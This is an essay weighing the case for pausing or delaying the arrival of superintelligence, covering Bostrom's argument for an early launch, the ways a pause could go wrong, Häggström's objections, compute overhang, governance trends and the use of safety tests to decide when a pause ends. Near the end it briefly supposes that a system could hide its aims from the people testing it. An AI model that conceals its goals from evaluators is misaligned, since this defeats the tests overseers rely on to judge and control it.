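Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, so he thinks the best plan in some cases is to reach AGI sooner than planned and begin this productive period earlier. He describes hurrying to AGI and then pausing before its full release as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

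Plan A similarly has fairly fast progress to expert-level AI and then a halt. But its halt lasts about half a decade and needs an international agreement, while Bostrom's pauses usually last months or a few years.

He also objects to treating a delay as temporary just because the world eventually recovers, since people who die during the delay never reach the later date. At his figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 7 million people die in six weeks and 620 million in ten years, though superintelligence could not have saved all of them at once. Old and sick people have the most to lose by waiting, as do the poor, who tend to die younger and have less to lose if an early launch goes wrong. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would usually favor an earlier launch.

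Waiting would be much less deadly if medicine improved first. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related deaths will drop by 90 percent within five years, even without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then be no more deadly than waiting less than ten years is now. Plan A predicts cures for cancer by 2035, because expert-level AIs would be working on medicine during the delay. If that prediction is right, Bostrom's reasoning would allow a longer halt before superintelligence.

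### Ways to pause badly

These calculations treat the date as something a single person can choose. In practice, Bostrom argues, a pause could go wrong in many ways. Some of the harm could come from the campaign for it:

- Nothing terrible happens after people ignore the warnings, so the public stops listening to those who gave them.
- Governments notice how important AI is and compete harder.
- Some campaigners become violent, and opinion grows too polarized for careful policy.
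- AI companies and officials join forces to play down the risks and sideline safety researchers.

Other harm would come during the pause itself:

- It starts too early, achieves little, and makes people unwilling to pause when it would help.
- Badly written rules produce paperwork in place of safety.
- Development moves underground or to less careful countries.
- An exemption for national security moves the work into the military.
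- Countries that have agreed to stop cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
- A recession makes people pessimistic and more hostile to one another.
- People remain exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could reduce.
- Enforcement gives governments totalitarian powers.

The pause could also end badly, with a sudden jump in capability, or not end at all.

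Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these is, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. Some items also contradict one another, since a pause can't both change nothing because development moves elsewhere and be so effective that it becomes permanent. But the list does show that harm depends on the type of pause. He thinks the safest is one in which a company uses up its own lead, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. A worldwide ban with no exceptions would avoid militarization but carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centers were idle.

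### Objections to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked that Bostrom, who did much to make people care about the distant future, had left it out of his paper. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* argues that the paper's stated limits let Bostrom deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion by calling it the mere result of a calculation. Bostrom does say that other factors matter and that his analysis supports no particular policy, but readers who remember only the slogan could easily take it as advice.

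The best length of delay depends heavily on whether later generations count. To include them, the calculation can replace an individual's annual chance of death with the annual chance that humanity dies out from some cause other than AI. Suppose that chance is 1 in 10,000, and that the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Humanity then has the best chance of survival if it waits about 51 years, compared with eight months when only existing people's life expectancy counts. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 1 in 1,000 a year, the best wait is still 29 years. These figures assume that safety research would keep improving steadily for decades and that the delay would hold, both of which are doubtful. Even so, Bostrom and the supporters of a long delay disagree largely about whose lives to count.

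Häggström also thinks Bostrom misrepresents what living people want. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for caution using a figure from health economics, but applying it to the simple choice between 40 and 1,400 years of life lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 percent to about 93 percent. That is still far above what Häggström expects people to accept. Either people would change their minds after thinking about very long lives, or the model leaves out much of what they value, including children not yet born.

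Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. The need for consent is a strong moral argument against a few companies deciding alone. But a healthy majority could then vote to wait while a dying minority lost its only chance of survival. Neither launching nor waiting would have everybody's consent, though a failed launch would also kill people who had voted against it.

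In the same essay, Häggström criticized Amodei for *The Adolescence of Technology*, which ended with the words "We have no time to lose". Amodei's September request for extra time addresses part of that criticism but still leaves the decision to governments and companies.

### Overhang

Some people fear a sudden jump in capability after a pause. The jump would come from an overhang, meaning computing power, or better methods for using it, that builds up while development is stopped.

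Suppose that AGI needs 1,000 units of computing power and superintelligence needs 16,000, and that the available supply doubles every year. Without a pause, people see steadily stronger systems over the four years between the two. If governments stop development for four years just after AGI arrives, the supply still reaches 16,000 units by the end of the pause. A company could then go straight to superintelligence in one training run.

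People have four years with AGI with or without the pause, but the pause takes away their chance to learn from the systems in between. They could lose much more if the pause began before AGI, because the first system after it might be superintelligent and they would have had no years with AGI.

The size of the overhang depends on whether people keep making chips. If chipmakers lost customers and the supply took four years to double, it would reach only 2,000 during the pause, and three years of doubling would remain afterward. If only the largest training runs stopped, companies would probably keep buying chips to serve customers, so the overhang would be large.

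Past pauses offer evidence on both sides. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but their laboratories kept designing them. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest human-made explosion ever. This shows that work can accumulate during a ban, but not that the pause made Soviet weapons better than steady testing would have. During the long halt in reactor construction, by contrast, suppliers and skilled workers disappeared, and no burst followed. In AI, neural networks advanced suddenly around 2012, when researchers began using graphics chips that gamers had been buying for years.

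AI companies resemble the weapons laboratories more than the reactor builders, at least during a pause of a few years, since they would keep their staff and have a strong reason to prepare for the restart. An overhang is therefore likely after a halt that stops only training. The resulting jump is much less certain to be catastrophic, because power supplies, failed experiments and the need for new data could slow it down.

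Plan A tries to avoid the problem by letting AI advance slowly under the ceiling, so that people see the systems in between. Some readers in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario want to go further. One proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, and thought rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years. A scenario author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had many.

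Another reader would restrict chips but not algorithms, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. If about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on having computing power for experiments, as one commenter estimated, fewer chips would also mean fewer new methods waiting to be used. Others fear that researchers will find a method so efficient that ordinary computers are enough, and chip controls would then fail. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members were unsure about secret projects and had different intuitions about them while writing.

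### Better or worse people to decide

Even without an overhang, a delay would change who makes the decisions and what they believe. One reader who favored dismantling the factories thought the world might make as much progress toward democracy, peace and stability in the next hundred years as Europe has since 1926. France and Germany, recent enemies in 1926, are now close allies. If the United States and China were also close allies in 2126, the reader would feel much better about restarting AI.

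Other moral changes also suggest that a later transition would be better. In 1800 slavery was legal in much of the world, and almost no country let women vote in national elections. However, people judge past values by their present ones, so nearly any change that produced the present values will look like progress. This weakens the argument but does not refute it, because abolishing slavery also gave enslaved people what they themselves wanted.

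The more serious difficulty is that a trend over a century is a poor guide to a single decade. A 14-year delay starting in 1926 would have ended in 1940, when German troops occupied Paris. To use invented figures, if the quality of government improved by 1 point a year on average, but luck typically moved it by 5 points in any single year, luck could outweigh the trend over a decade, though probably not over a century.

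| Length of delay | Chance that government is better at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 58% |
| 2 years | 61% |
| 10 years | 74% |
| 100 years | 98% |

Any agreement to enforce a delay would probably collapse before the delay was long enough to rely on the trend. At the failure rate estimated in Plan A, its deal would have about a 1 in 700 chance of surviving for a century. The trend favors a century-long delay, which nobody knows how to maintain, but gives only modest support to a ten-year one.

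The recent trend may also be downward. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, found that more countries declined than improved in every year from 2006 to 2024. If that continued, a delay to 2040 would leave the decision to less democratic governments than those of 2030. Nobody knows whether it will. The few countries that lead in AI also matter much more here than the worst-governed ones.

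AI itself could make a later transition better or worse through its effects during the delay. Alexander describes a hope that AI forecasters with good track records will show voters and politicians where each policy leads. Kokotajlo adds better lie detectors and a public that expects companies to prove their systems safe. But Bostrom warns that systems close to AGI could damage people's ability to know what is true, disrupt politics or lead to a major war. For a delay of ten years, these effects seem more important than the long-run trend, and there has been too little experience with such systems to tell which effects will dominate.

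### When good and bad are equally likely

Perhaps nobody can tell whether a delay would improve the world. Suppose it is equally likely to make every later year 2 units better or every later year 2 units worse, in a future that lasts 10,000 years. It would then add or remove 20,000 units, and the expected change would be zero. If a one-year delay with a fixed end date also loses 9 units, as in the earlier example, its expected value is −9 units. People who can't tell whether a delay would make later years better or worse would therefore have a weak reason not to delay.

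But the stakes are still so large that even a slight improvement in the odds is valuable. Raising the chance of the good result from 50 to 51 percent would add 400 expected units. Lengthening the delay from one year to ten would lose only about 81 more, which a 0.2-point improvement in the odds would make up. What governments do during a delay, and who controls it, therefore matters more than how long it lasts. Length still matters where a particular task needs time, such as building inspection equipment, which Plan A estimates will take one to two years.

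The ability to end a delay early also changes the calculation. Suppose governments review the delay and end it if conditions are getting worse, and this halves the damage in the bad case. The good result still adds 20,000 units, but the bad one removes only 10,000, so the expected value becomes a gain of 5,000. Reviewers would need to notice what has already gone wrong, such as companies moving their work abroad, safety research stalling, or officials using inspections against their opponents, but they wouldn't need to forecast politics years ahead.

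Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the end of a pause with a model of safety tests. In the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 80 percent or 10 percent. If it passes one test, the chance that its risk is 80 percent falls from 50 to 18 percent, and after a second pass it falls to about 5 percent. Such tests cannot easily distinguish a risk of 10 percent from one of 20 percent, but they are a better basis for deciding when to launch than a date chosen in advance. They would not work if a system could hide its aims from the testers, as Kokotajlo fears.

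The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the tools to slow down. That request makes sense even to somebody unsure whether a later transition would be better or worse, because the tools give governments a choice without committing them to use it. Someone must still decide when to start and stop using the tools, and this is the least developed part of Plan A, in which two presidents settle such matters by threats. If the governments agreed on tests beforehand, and each could run them on the other's models, they could halt development when a model failed, without an argument between presidents.
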